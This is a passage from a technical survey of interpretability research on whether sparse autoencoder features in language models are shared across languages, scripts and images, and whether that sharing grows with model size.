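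The finding matters for the comparison between Haiku and the smaller model because that comparison used paragraphs, and the gap may differ at other lengths. Suppose the smaller model's overlap rises from 0.10 after a sentence to 0.25 after a page, and the larger model's rises from 0.20 to 0.30. The larger model then shares twice as much after a sentence but only 1.2 times as much after a page. This would suggest that the larger model mainly needs less context to reach a common representation, rather than having many more concepts in common. The gap could also widen with length. To find out which happens, researchers would have to measure both models at several lengths and subtract the baseline at each one, since the baseline also changes with length.

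### Shared grammar and shared tasks in open models

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for grammatical features shared across languages in two open-weight models of the same size: Meta's Llama 3 8B, trained mainly on English, and Aya 23 8B, designed for 23 languages.

The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of each model, using mostly English text. From the same layer, they trained a simple classifier for each language and grammatical property, such as gender, number or tense. They found the 32 features that most influenced each classifier's decision and compared the lists across languages. The overlap reached 50% for some properties, which means that two lists of 32 had about 21 features in common. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

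As a baseline, Brinkmann and colleagues measured how much the features for two different properties overlapped, and found an average of 13.9%. The overlap between "singular" and "masculine" was 40.6%, as one would expect when a single word such as the French "il" expresses both. When they removed every feature that was influential in at least two languages, the accuracy of Llama's classifiers fell to 61%, which is close to guessing. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of those features cut it to 64%, so a small group of features that recur across many languages accounts for most of the drop.

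The features on these lists influence a classifier, but the model itself may not use them in the same way. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore also steered the features while the models translated sentences, and could change properties such as tense or number in the output. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) provides more direct evidence from tests of a single translation feature in each of Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. Deleting the feature made translations worse for every combination of instruction language and language pair in Gemma 2, and for all but one in Gemma 3. Some of these combinations involved no English, although the SAE for Gemma 2 had learned its features mainly from English text.

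A model may also share a feature between languages but use it less in some of them. In *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected features that were prominent when Gemma 2 9B solved a mathematics problem in English and absent when it failed the same problem in another language, such as Korean. Adding these features while the model worked in Korean raised its score on 311 problems from 49.2% to 52.4%, a gain of about ten problems, compared with 56.9% in English. Suppressing the features in English lowered the score more than suppressing random ones did. But in Vietnamese, adding random features helped slightly more than adding the chosen ones (52.3% against 51.8%), so the evidence that these particular features transfer reasoning between languages is weak. If Song and colleagues are right, a measure that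 counts features only as on or off will overstate how alike two languages are inside the model.

### Features for one language or one script

Some features are largely specific to one language. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) ranks features by their average activation in one language minus their average in nine others. One feature in Gemma 2 2B has an average activation of 16.5 on Chinese text, 4.7 on Japanese, 2.5 on Korean and 0 on English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. Deng and colleagues found features like this in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Deleting the top two features for a language increased the model's prediction error on that language far more than on others. In some layers, however, one of the top French features was also a top Spanish one.

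Language-specific features are compatible with shared concepts, because a model that stores every concept once still needs some features to mark the language. One test by Deng and colleagues suggests that their features do this. When they put a Korean or French noun at the end of a Spanish sentence, the Spanish feature was more active on the noun than when the noun stood alone, and the French feature was less active on the French noun. The features therefore respond to the language of the passage, not just to individual words.

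Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, found that many of these features are tied to a script as well as to a language. They automatically converted sentences in languages such as Hindi and Chinese to Latin letters, then identified each language's features separately in the two versions. The overlap between the two sets was mostly below 0.3 and stayed low at every depth of Llama 3.2 1B, whereas features that marked Hindi regardless of script would have appeared in both. The romanized text didn't activate English features either, as its overlap with English was near zero. Scrambling the word order had much less effect, and for languages with distinctive scripts the overlap with the original often exceeded 0.7.

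This is a weaker objection to Anthropic's account than it looks, because Verma and colleagues measured only units that respond selectively to one or a few languages. Their method excludes any feature that fires equally in all of them, such as Haiku's antonym features. Their experiments on neurons also suggest that the units they studied mostly control the form of the output. When they replaced the activations of neurons specific to Hindi in its own script with averages from English text, Llama 3.2 1B switched to fluent English. When they did the same to neurons that respond to Hindi in either script, the model's predictions barely changed. So the low overlap shows that models have no single marker for "Hindi", but not whether they have a single feature for "bridge" across scripts. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests more directly whether features follow meaning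 or script, using three sizes of Gemma 3 and Serbian, which people write in both Cyrillic and Latin letters.

### Does sharing grow with size or with training?

Verma and colleagues repeated their test on larger models and found little evidence that sharing increases with size. The separation between scripts in Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B persisted in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The larger models could translate romanized text quite well, so an inability to process it doesn't explain the separation. However, there is less reason to expect features that mark language to merge as a model grows than any other kind of feature discussed here.

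Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, measured features of every kind. They trained small models from scratch on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese text, varied the English share from 20% to 90%, and then trained a cross-layer transcoder on each model. They knew exactly which languages each model had seen and gave the transcoders equal amounts of each, which removes two of the uncertainties in the Haiku comparison. They measured how multilingual each feature is by calculating its entropy across languages, as Heap and colleagues did across tokens, and rescaled it so that a feature that fires on only one language scores 0 and one that fires equally on all five scores 1. The score doesn't require a feature to respond to the same content in each language, so a feature for full stops would also score close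 to 1.

In the 12-layer models, which have about 178 million weights, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. Llama 3.2 1B had the same pattern. In the 4-layer model, with about 68 million weights, all layers scored about the same. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the pattern needs a minimum model size, but the real reason may be depth. They found that much of the computation in the first few layers of the 12-layer model joins fragments of Arabic words, and that the last layers specialise in producing a particular language. A 4-layer model has few layers left between these two stages. The training data also differed, with translated children's stories for the small model and web text for the 12-layer ones. The comparison suggests a threshold that even a fairly small model can cross, but it can't show whether sharing continues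 to increase beyond it.

Other studies suggest that training matters at least as much as size. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) followed the multilingual model BLOOM-1B through training, during which its size stayed constant. For a grammatical task, the ten most influential features in each language overlapped more as training went on. The overlap was higher among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese than for Arabic or Hindi. Late in training, Arabic shared more features with the other languages than Hindi did, perhaps because Arabic makes up 5% of the training text and Hindi only 2%.

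*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models that had each seen only one language. It used CKA, which measures whether two models treat the same pairs of sentences as similar or different. CKA compares whole activation vectors rather than features. The similarity between models of different languages rose steadily as the training text for each grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. Since no model saw a second language, part of the common structure must come from the subject matter that texts in all languages describe.

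This complicates the inference from Haiku. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so larger models may share more features across languages because of their extra training, not their size. The distinction matters for predictions, because a large model with little multilingual training might not share more than a small one with a lot. It hardly matters to someone choosing between two commercial models, since the larger one would still share more.

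Sharing also depends on the model family. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that languages shared less than 15% of features in 37 of 78 combinations of model and layer. Sharing was already heavy in Gemma, while in two Qwen models it increased with depth in a closely similar pattern. Comparing a small model from one family with a large one from another would therefore confuse the effect of size with other differences between the families. Anthropic's result remains the most direct evidence that sharing grows with size, but it is also the least publicly documented.

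### Whether the shared features are English

Some researchers have argued that language models translate their input into English, reason in English and translate the answer back. If so, the shared features would be English concepts that other languages connect to, and their apparent abstraction would reflect the dominance of English. Lindsey and colleagues think that Haiku's middle layers use genuinely multilingual features, but that English is the default output. The features for saying "large" act more strongly on the English words than on their French or Chinese equivalents, and answers in other languages depend more on additional features specific to one word in one language.

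Harrasse and colleagues trained a model on French, German, Arabic and Chinese in equal parts, with no English. Its features followed the same pattern across the layers as those of the models trained with English, and were most multilingual in layers 5 and 6, so a shared space can form without English. But the overlap between English features and those of other languages, which ranged from 77% to 84%, rose with the share of English in the training text. The features of the other languages overlapped with one another by 89%.

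Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used a different method to find where a model selects its output language. They picked sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another. They then copied the activation vector at the last token of the prompt from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time, and checked how the output changed. As a control, they also copied vectors from runs on other sentences. If another sentence's vector works just as well, the vector carries information about the language or the task but none about the sentence's content.

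In Gemma 3 4B the output switched to English at layers 15 and 16, no matter which sentence the vector came from. From layer 17 the vector from the right sentence did better than the others. A reading test confirmed this. Copying a vector from the same question in a language where the model succeeded raised accuracy from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while vectors from other questions never did better than guessing. The choice among languages other than English came several layers later. The same order appeared in two other models:

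| Model | Switch to English | Content | Choice of another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (34 layers) | Layer 16 | Layer 17 | Layer 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B (32 layers) | Layer 18 | Layer 19 | Layer 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Layer 13 | Layer 14 | Layer 24 |

These results support an English default in the output of all three models, but they don't show that the concepts themselves are English. Qian and Scherrer didn't vary size or training within a model family, so the table can't show whether the default weakens in larger models.

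Qian and Scherrer also found that SAE features represent this default poorly. In Gemma, 50 chosen features accounted for 80% of the difference between the good and bad runs at layer 13, but for only 48% at layer 15 and 54% at layer 16, where the switch to English happens. Copying whole vectors produced English in 76–97% of outputs, while adding and removing the features that seemed to represent the languages did so in only 0–5%, even though the SAE reconstructed the activations well. Qian and Scherrer acknowledge that another dictionary might do better. But with the dictionaries they used, a researcher who counted the features that languages share could find many and still miss the signal that makes the model answer in English.

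## Do larger models share more features between text and images?

Whether larger models share more features between text and images is still untested, because none of the studies below varies model size while keeping everything else the same. Claude 3 Sonnet has features that fire on both images and text about the same thing, such as a photograph of a bridge and a sentence about it. These features can't be responding to spelling or grammar, because the photograph contains no words. But in several open models that handle images, most of the features that researchers found fire only on images or only on text.

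### A photograph of the bridge

Templeton and colleagues trained Sonnet's dictionaries on text alone and then gave the model pictures. Some features fired strongly on pictures of all kinds, so the researchers removed every feature that also fired on a picture of the singer Taylor Swift. On a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge, the strongest remaining feature was the bridge feature they had already found in text. The next two were for places in San Francisco and the city's phone numbers, and the fourth was for landmarks and nature trails.

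The SAE can't have created this match, because its training data included no images. So Sonnet must represent the photograph partly along the same direction it uses for text about the bridge.

Two computer-security features connect software with physical objects, as well as text with pictures. The security-flaw feature also fires on pictures of people getting past security measures. A feature for backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system, also fires on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive inside.

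These examples don't show how common such features are. Templeton and colleagues say that many features respond to both text and images, but they don't give a proportion, and they looked for features that matched pictures they had chosen. A dictionary trained on text also can't learn a direction that Sonnet uses only for images. If Sonnet stored a separate concept of the bridge for photographs, the dictionary would lack it, and nobody would count it as a failure to share. Templeton and colleagues also didn't run the same test on a smaller model.

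### How an image enters a language model

In *Line of Sight* (2025), Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues studied LLaVA-Next, an open model that combines a language model, Vicuna 7B, with an image network called CLIP. CLIP was trained separately to give an image and its caption similar vectors. It divides an image into small patches and produces a vector for each. A two-layer network then converts these vectors to the form the language model uses for tokens. After that, the same layers process patches and words, so researchers can apply an SAE to the residual stream at a patch just as they would at a word.

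Researchers can therefore train an SAE on text and test it on images, as with Sonnet, or train it on both and see which features each kind of input activates. For the second method, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, define a modality score for each feature:

modality score = (mean activation on images) / (mean activation on images + mean activation on text).

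A feature that fires only on images scores 1, one that fires only on text scores 0, and one with a mean activation of 3 on images and 1 on text scores 0.75. A score near 0.5 doesn't prove abstraction, because a feature that fired on pictures of dogs and on commas in text could also score 0.5. To rule this out, researchers have to check whether the feature fires on matching images and texts, or look at what activates it in each.

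### Faces drawn in text

Some pictures are made of text, so researchers can test for shared features without any image input. ASCII art arranges keyboard characters into a picture, and SVG code describes a drawing as a list of shapes. In October 2025, Julius Tarng, Purvi Goel and Isaac Kauvar reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that one feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku fires on the eyes of an ASCII face, on the circles that form the eyes of an SVG face, and on descriptions of eyes in several languages. They had removed all comments from the drawings so that no word in them identified the eyes.

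The feature's activation depends on context. An @ sign activates it below the first lines of an ASCII head, but not on its own. In SVG, the eye circles activate it only if the circle for the face comes earlier in the code. When the researchers moved the eyes to the start of the code, the activation disappeared, even though the rest of the face came later. This suggests that the feature tracks what the model can infer from the code so far.

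In Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, the same features for eyes, mouth and nose fired on an SVG dog and on the ASCII face. They also misfired. When the researchers moved the code for the dog's mouth away from the code for its eyes, the mouth feature fired most strongly on the dog's red collar.

Steering features also changed what the model drew. Sonnet 4.5 was asked to draw a face in the style of an example. It drew a frown when the researchers suppressed a feature that promotes the word "smile", and a straight mouth when they suppressed it less. Strengthening a feature for saying "cat" added ears and whiskers. The researchers had found these features using ordinary sentences, which is good evidence that prose and drawing code share features that affect the output.

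The update reports such features in models "ranging from Haiku 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5", but it doesn't show whether larger models have more of them. The two models come from different generations, and the update gives examples rather than the proportion of shared features in each. The images were also SVG code rather than pixels. SVG code often appears in training text near words that name what it draws, so a model could learn the connection without ever seeing an image.

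### Features in open models that accept images

Rajaram and colleagues used captioned images to train SAEs, each with room for about 32,000 features, at five layers of LLaVA-Next. For 25 randomly chosen features from each layer, human raters described what activated the feature in images and in text, and said whether the two descriptions matched. Text and images mostly had separate features, but the share of matching ones grew in deeper layers. With 25 features per layer, the estimates are rough. If the true share were 40%, the measured share would typically be off by about 10 percentage points.

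The deeper layers may also be where sharing matters least. When the researchers set the vectors at all image positions to zero from some layer onwards, this ruined LLaVA-Next's descriptions in early layers but hardly affected their coherence after layer 12. By then the model seems to have moved what it needs from the image into the vectors at the text positions. A feature at layer 20 could therefore fire on both a photograph and a word while its activity on the photograph has little effect on the answer. (Coherence is an imperfect measure here, because a description can read well and still be wrong.)

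Steering experiments support this reading. To make LLaVA-Next describe one kind of object as another, Rajaram and colleagues took the average vector for images of each kind and added the difference to the image positions. When they steered a photograph of hay bales towards "pizza", the model described a picnic. But steering vectors built from words instead of images did no better than random ones. If the model used one direction for both the word and the picture, the vectors built from words should have worked too.

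*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports a more favourable result for LLaVA 1.5, an earlier model of the same type. For each object class it examined, the study compared the 1% of features most active on images with the 1% most active on text, and found consistent overlap for most classes. The paper describes this result as preliminary and qualitative. Features that fire on almost anything could also contribute to the overlap, as they did for Sonnet, so the comparison needs a baseline from mismatched classes.

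The SAE's design affects how much sharing it finds. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, trained SAEs on image patches and text in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, another open model. On a measure of how consistently each feature stuck to one concept, a standard SAE at layer 15 scored 0.87 on text but only 0.49 on images. One feature, for example, fired on a park bench and also on the grass around it. The researchers then grouped the patches of each image into regions and changed the training loss to discourage a feature from firing in several regions and to encourage the patches within a region to use the same few features.

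With this change, the proportion of features whose image and text descriptions matched rose by 4.3% at layer 5, and the SAE still explained over 99% of the variance. The language model was the same, so all of the increase came from the SAE. A similar difference between two models of different sizes could easily come from how well the SAE suited each one.

### Most features of joint embedding models fire on one kind of input

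The clearest evidence against widespread sharing comes from models that place images and captions in the same vector space. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained SAEs on four such models (CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2). In all four, most features had modality scores near 0 or 1, meaning they responded almost entirely to images or almost entirely to text. When the researchers weighted the features by how strongly they fire, features that respond to only one kind of input held almost all the weight.

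These features recur across training runs. The researchers trained five SAEs on SigLIP2 with different random seeds. The similarity between dictionaries was only 0.16 across all 4,096 features, but 0.92 among the 512 strongest features of each, which carry about 99% of the total activation. The strongest features also stayed much the same when the researchers varied the mix of training data from five images per caption to five captions per image.

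But the SAE may be responsible for part of the split. Papadimitriou and colleagues tested how well each feature's direction, used alone, could tell an image from a caption. For many features that fired on only one kind of input, the direction did little better than guessing, so it seemed to represent content. The researchers attribute this to the SAE's cut-off. As an invented example, suppose a feature fires only above 0.5, and pictures of surfboards reach 0.55 while captions about them reach 0.45. The two values are close, but the feature fires only on the pictures, so its modality score is 1.

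*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) supports this explanation. On the same four models, standard SAEs learned separate features for images and text, while an SAE based on matching pursuit found more features that fire on both. Matching pursuit picks features one at a time, each to account for what the previous ones left unexplained. The first few can account for the general difference between images and text, so later ones can represent shared content, such as a zebra. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) found that some strong single-modality features are small variations around an offset common to one kind of input. Such features may encode little beyond whether the input is an image or text.

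The directions of matching image and text features can also differ. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, trained one SAE on images and another on captions for CLIP and three similar models, then paired the features that tended to fire together on matching inputs. Even the best-matched pairs usually pointed in somewhat different directions. A feature for baseball in images and one for baseball in captions had a cosine similarity of 0.58. A single feature halfway between them would have a similarity of about 0.89 with each, and would miss about 21% of the squared length of either. An SAE with spare capacity can avoid that error by learning two features.

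Under either explanation, the models can still treat a picture of baseball and the word as related. A similarity of 0.58 is high in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where two random directions would have a similarity near zero. Papadimitriou and colleagues describe such pairs as bridges between images and text. They score each pair by taking how often the two features fire together on matching inputs and multiplying it by the similarity of their directions. One image feature can have several partners, as when a feature for surfboards connects to a cluster of features for related captions. A reader then has to learn more labels than if the model had one feature for both, and also which labels belong together.

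### What a comparison of sizes would have to measure

The studies above can't show how feature sharing changes with model size, because LLaVA-Next and Qwen2.5-VL-7B both have language models of about 7 billion weights, and the joint embedding models work differently from either. The direction of the trend is also unclear in theory, since a larger model might learn more of what a photograph and a sentence have in common but also has more room to store the two separately.

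A useful experiment would compare several sizes of one model family, each with the same image network and training data. The image network matters because CLIP has already learned to match images with captions before the language model receives any images. If a larger model also had a better image network, any increase in shared features might come from that network.

The researchers would then record the features active on matching images and captions, and on mismatched pairs as a baseline. The usual overlap measure works badly here because an image produces far more vectors than a short caption. If an image activates 2,000 features and its caption activates 200, the overlap can't exceed 200/2,000, or 0.1, even if all the caption's features also fire on the image. The proportion of the caption's features that also fire on the image is more informative.

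Dictionary width is the hardest thing to control. Lee and colleagues show, for a simplified SAE, that a dictionary with at least two features per concept will have separate image and text features wherever their directions differ, while a narrower one must merge some of them. Suppose a small model has 4,000 concepts, a larger one has 8,000, and both store each concept in two directions, one for text and one for images. A dictionary with 10,000 features has room for all 8,000 directions of the small model but not for the 16,000 of the larger one. The larger model would appear to share more features, although neither shares any. Widening its dictionary to 20,000 would remove the effect. Researchers would therefore need to train SAEs of several widths on each model and check whether the larger model shares more at similar reconstruction error. They would also need to test each model at several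 depths, since sharing in LLaVA-Next changed from layer to layer.

Finally, the researchers would steer each model by finding features using text alone and changing them at the image positions, then check whether its description of the image changes to match. LLaVA-Next largely failed a version of this test that used directions taken from words. If larger models in the same family passed it more often, that would be much better evidence of growing abstraction than a higher count of features that fire on both text and images.

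## Comparing model sizes within one family

Researchers already have most of what they need for a controlled comparison of text models by size. Several developers release families of language models, each with a few sizes that share a design and similar training data. Models in a family usually share a tokenizer, so a researcher can give two of them identical tokens and compare the active features position by position. Comparing within a family also separates the effect of size from differences between families, though the larger models have often been trained on more text.

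### The open dictionaries

Training an SAE for every layer of a large model takes a lot of computation, so most comparisons rely on suites, which are sets of SAEs that a laboratory has already trained and published. The best suite for this question is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind made for its Gemma 3 models. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, by Sripad Karne, uses it on models with about 1, 12 and 27 billion weights, and Qian and Scherrer used it on one with 4 billion. The suite contains JumpReLU SAEs, which come in several widths for each model, including 16,384 and about 262,000 features, and at more than one L0.

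Other SAE suites are less suited to this question. Qian and Scherrer used TopK SAEs for Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, only one size from each family. Verma and colleagues had dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama models with 1 and 8 billion weights, but the models come from different releases. An earlier Google suite covers Gemma 2 at 2 and 9 billion weights.

Qian and Scherrer also point out that, in any suite, analyzing features can't reveal anything the SAE fails to reconstruct. If one SAE captured 85% of a small model's activity and another captured 75% of a large model's, comparing their features would leave out more of the large model's activity.

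### What has to stay fixed

Six things besides model size can change a measure of abstraction. A good comparison holds each of them constant or shows that it doesn't affect the measure.

- Dictionary width has to be judged against the length of the model's vectors. A dictionary of 16,384 features has about seven features per dimension in Gemma 2 2B, whose vectors contain 2,304 numbers, and fewer than five in Gemma 2 9B, whose vectors contain 3,584. Equal widths therefore give the larger model a coarser dictionary.
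- A higher L0 adds weaker features to both sets, and these may overlap more or less than the strong ones do.
- Depth has to be relative. Layer 16 is about two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 1B but only a quarter of the way through Gemma 3 27B.
- Text length affects overlap, and so does the choice of tokens. When Karne took each feature's highest activation anywhere in a sentence, the overlaps in Gemma 3 27B bunched near 1, and related sentences no longer stood out clearly from unrelated ones. Reading only the last token separated them.
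- Training data matters for both networks. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared SAEs trained on different text and accepted a match only if neither feature had a rival partner. Between 25% and 57% of the directions matched.
- The labeller can create a difference where none exists. Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite both labelled features at layer 53 of Gemma 3 27B for Karne's study. A classifier judged that 55% of Sonnet's labels described content, as opposed to spelling, formatting or a language, and that 70% of Gemini's did.

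### One sentence in four forms

Serbian suits this question because a program can convert its Cyrillic text to Latin script without losing anything, so a researcher can change the script while keeping the language, wording and meaning the same.

Karne took 300 sentences from news, instructional and travel texts, each in four forms: English, Serbian in Latin letters, Serbian in Cyrillic, and Russian. Every sentence also had a rewording and an unrelated text of about the same length, which gave 3,600 texts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the rewordings and translated them, and native speakers corrected 4% of the English ones, 9% of the Russian and 29% of the Serbian. Most corrections changed one to three words.

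For each text, Karne recorded the features active on the last token at every layer of Gemma 3 27B, using dictionaries of 16,384 features with an L0 between 10 and 20. The table gives the average overlap across all 62 layers for pairs of texts that differ in one or more ways. Its last column converts the overlap into a number of shared features. If two texts have n active features each and share s of them, the overlap is s/(2n − s). The column uses n = 22 because Karne counted about 22 active features per text at layer 31, so it is only a rough guide for other layers.

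| What differs | Texts compared | Average overlap | Shared features out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 | 19 |
| Wording | English and an English rewording | 0.63 | 17 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | 15 |
| Script, wording and language | English and a Russian rewording | 0.39 | 12 |
| All of these and meaning | English and an unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 5 |

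An English sentence and its Russian rewording share about 12 of 22 features, compared with 5 for unrelated sentences. The overlap peaks at 0.57, or about 16 features, a little before the middle of the network. So most of the features active on one sentence can also be active on another that has the same meaning but a different alphabet, vocabulary and grammar. This is stronger evidence than the six sentences about the Golden Gate Bridge because it covers 300 sentences on many topics and has a baseline.

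Karne then repeated the measurement on Gemma 3 1B and 12B and plotted all three models by relative depth. In each, changing the script had the smallest effect, and the English–Russian overlap stayed well above the baseline, which was nearly the same at every size. Karne concludes that the pattern is robust to model size, but gives no average overlap for each size and doesn't claim that sharing grows with size. The study shows that a model with 1 billion weights already shares features between English and Russian.

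### How a wider dictionary changes the score

Suppose an English text and a Russian text each have 22 active features, 12 of which they share. They have 32 distinct features in total, so their overlap is 12/32, or 0.38. If a wider dictionary splits four of the shared features into separate English and Russian versions, each text still has 22 active features, but they share only 8, and the overlap is 8/36, or 0.22. The overlap has fallen by about two-fifths, though the model represents both texts exactly as before.

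Karne tested the effect of width by replacing the 16,384-feature dictionaries of Gemma 3 27B with ones 16 times as wide. The overlap fell throughout the network, but the shape of the curves hardly changed. Karne attributes the fall to the wider dictionary having fewer active features. That can't fully explain it, because halving every count in the example, to 11 active features and 6 shared ones, still gives an overlap of 6/16, or 0.38. The overlap falls only if shared features decline by a larger proportion than unshared ones, as they would if the wider dictionary split some shared features by language. A team that gave a large model a much wider dictionary than a small one might therefore find that sharing declines with model size, which is the opposite of the error that equal widths can cause.

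In Karne's results for Llama 3.1 8B, the overlap between the two Serbian scripts averaged 0.48, compared with 0.73 in Gemma 3 27B, though the comparisons ranked in a broadly similar order in both models. The two tests used different models, tokenizers, SAE types and widths, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these.

### Why script matters less here than in romanized text

Karne found that script had a small effect, while Verma and colleagues found low overlap for romanized Hindi and Chinese. These results are compatible because Karne counted every active feature and Verma and colleagues counted only language-selective ones. In the table, the two scripts share 19 of 22 features, which leaves three that differ in each text. If those three mark the script, counting only them would show no overlap.

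The texts also differ in how common they are in ordinary writing. Serbian readers see both alphabets, so a model has probably seen plenty of each, but romanized Hindi or Chinese is much rarer. A model may treat an unusual form as separate, even if it can work out the meaning. Token count doesn't seem to explain Karne's result. Cyrillic text takes about 15% more tokens than the same Serbian in Latin letters, but that difference accounts for only 3% of the variation in overlap.

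### Labels that hold in English and fail in Serbian

Overlap describes whole sets of features, but a reader usually relies on the label of a single feature. Karne therefore tested whether a feature labeled as being about some content fires on that content in every form. The test covered features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian rewording, at four layers with Neuronpedia labels. The miss rate is the share of cases where such a feature did not fire on another version of the same sentence.

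At layer 53 of Gemma 3 27B, with Sonnet's labels, the features missed 7.3% of English rewordings and 30.1% of Serbian versions. They missed 34.6% of the Serbian versions in Cyrillic script and 25.6% of those in Latin script. The two scripts had equal miss rates near the start of the network, and the gap widened with depth. One feature labeled "damage" fired on a sentence about water spilling over a levee in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian, an exception its label doesn't mention.

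The comparison with English overstates the problem somewhat, because Karne selected features that already worked in English and Russian. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this bias, since Karne used neither to select features. Some misses also reflect poor labels rather than narrow features. Karne checked 60 misses by hand and found that 92% of the labels at least partly described the feature's strongest examples, but only 58% of the missed sentences contained the labelled concept. In the rest, the feature had fired on the English and Russian versions for a reason the label didn't cover.

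The same test gives the best available evidence on model size, although Karne draws no conclusion about size from it. The table below compares the three models, using Gemini's labels for each. The main figure is the miss rate for Serbian, averaged over the two scripts, and the bracketed figure is the miss rate for English rewordings.

| Approximate depth | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
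|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 13.8% (9.0%) | 23.2% (15.5%) | 19.5% (13.6%) |
| One half | 35.6% (15.2%) | 20.4% (11.7%) | 21.8% (9.5%) |
| Two-thirds | 36.8% (7.1%) | 26.0% (8.5%) | 22.3% (8.3%) |
| Six-sevenths | 53.8% (5.9%) | 32.6% (10.0%) | 26.3% (7.9%) |

From the middle of the network onwards, features in the larger models carry over to Serbian more reliably than those in the 1B model. At the deepest layer, the 1B model's features miss more than half of the Serbian versions, and the 27B model's miss about a quarter. Most of the improvement comes between 1B and 12B, with only a small step from 12B to 27B, where the uncertainty ranges overlap. English misses show no such trend at the deepest layer, so the larger models' features don't just fire more readily on everything.

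This modestly supports the view that abstraction grows with size, but the evidence has two weaknesses. All three models had dictionaries of the same width, which favours the larger ones if coarse features cover more languages. The 1B model may also have learned less Serbian. Karne suggests that training data explains the order of the languages, since English accounts for 40–45% of web pages in a large public crawl, Russian for 6–7% and Serbian for under 0.3%. A larger model trained on more text would have had more Serbian in its training data even if the proportions were the same.

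The disadvantage of Cyrillic also doesn't shrink with model size. At the deepest layer, the miss rate for Cyrillic versions was higher than for Latin ones by 8.8 percentage points in the 1B model, 9.4 in the 12B model and 8.0 in the 27B model. If the larger models had moved towards representing only meaning, this gap should have closed first, because the two versions differ only in their letters.

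### Matching features between two sizes

A different approach pairs individual features from a small and a large model. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the same text through two models with a common tokenizer and paired each feature in one with the feature in the other whose activations correlated best with its own. They then discarded pairs that fired mainly on spaces, punctuation and the like, pairs with no keyword in common among their top five tokens, and cases in which several features had the same partner.

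They compared how the features are arranged in each model, because the two models' vectors have different numbers of dimensions and the directions of the remaining pairs can't be compared one by one. One measure, SVCCA, finds the linear transformations that best align the two sets of directions and averages the resulting correlations, so 1 means a perfect fit. Between layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, it gave 0.70 for the matched features and 0.009 for random pairs. A stricter measure, which compares the distances between features in one model with those in the other, gave only 0.195, still far above chance.

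The result shows that two sizes of Gemma arrange some of their features in a similar way. It doesn't show which model has more abstract features, since a pair of English-only features counts as much as a pair that covers ten languages. The filters may also remove the abstract pairs. If a feature for sorrow peaked on "grief" in one model and "mourning" in the other, the keyword rule would discard the pair. Lan and colleagues kept only 10–30% of pairs in these comparisons. Their Gemma sample had 22,500 tokens, so a feature that fires once in 10,000 tokens would have fired about twice, too rarely for a reliable match.

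In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) trained a linear map, plus a constant offset, to convert a small model's activation vectors into a larger model's, and another for the opposite direction. They could then run the first part of one model, convert its activation vectors and finish the computation in the other. When Gemma 2 9B did the first part and 2B finished, the prediction loss was 8% higher than 2B's own. When 2B did the first part and 9B finished, it was 39% higher than 9B's own. The larger model seems to contain most of the information the smaller one uses, but the reverse is much less true.

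Chen and colleagues also used the maps to move whole dictionaries between models. When they moved one from Gemma 2 2B to 9B, the share of variance left unexplained rose from 0.21 to 0.42, partly because a dictionary from the small model can reach only as many dimensions of the large model as the small model has. In a smaller pair, GPT-2 small and medium, they classed features as structural if they stayed active when another language model changed a sentence's content but kept its form, and as semantic if they did not. Structural features mostly transferred fairly well, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or badly.

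Chen and colleagues suggest that a larger model may use its extra dimensions mainly for increasingly specific meanings, while its handling of sentence structure stays much the same. If so, larger models gain detail as well as abstraction, and perhaps more detail than abstraction. But the evidence is indirect, because they measured how the small model's features fared in the large one and did not test features found only in the large model. They also describe the split between semantic and structural features as noisy.

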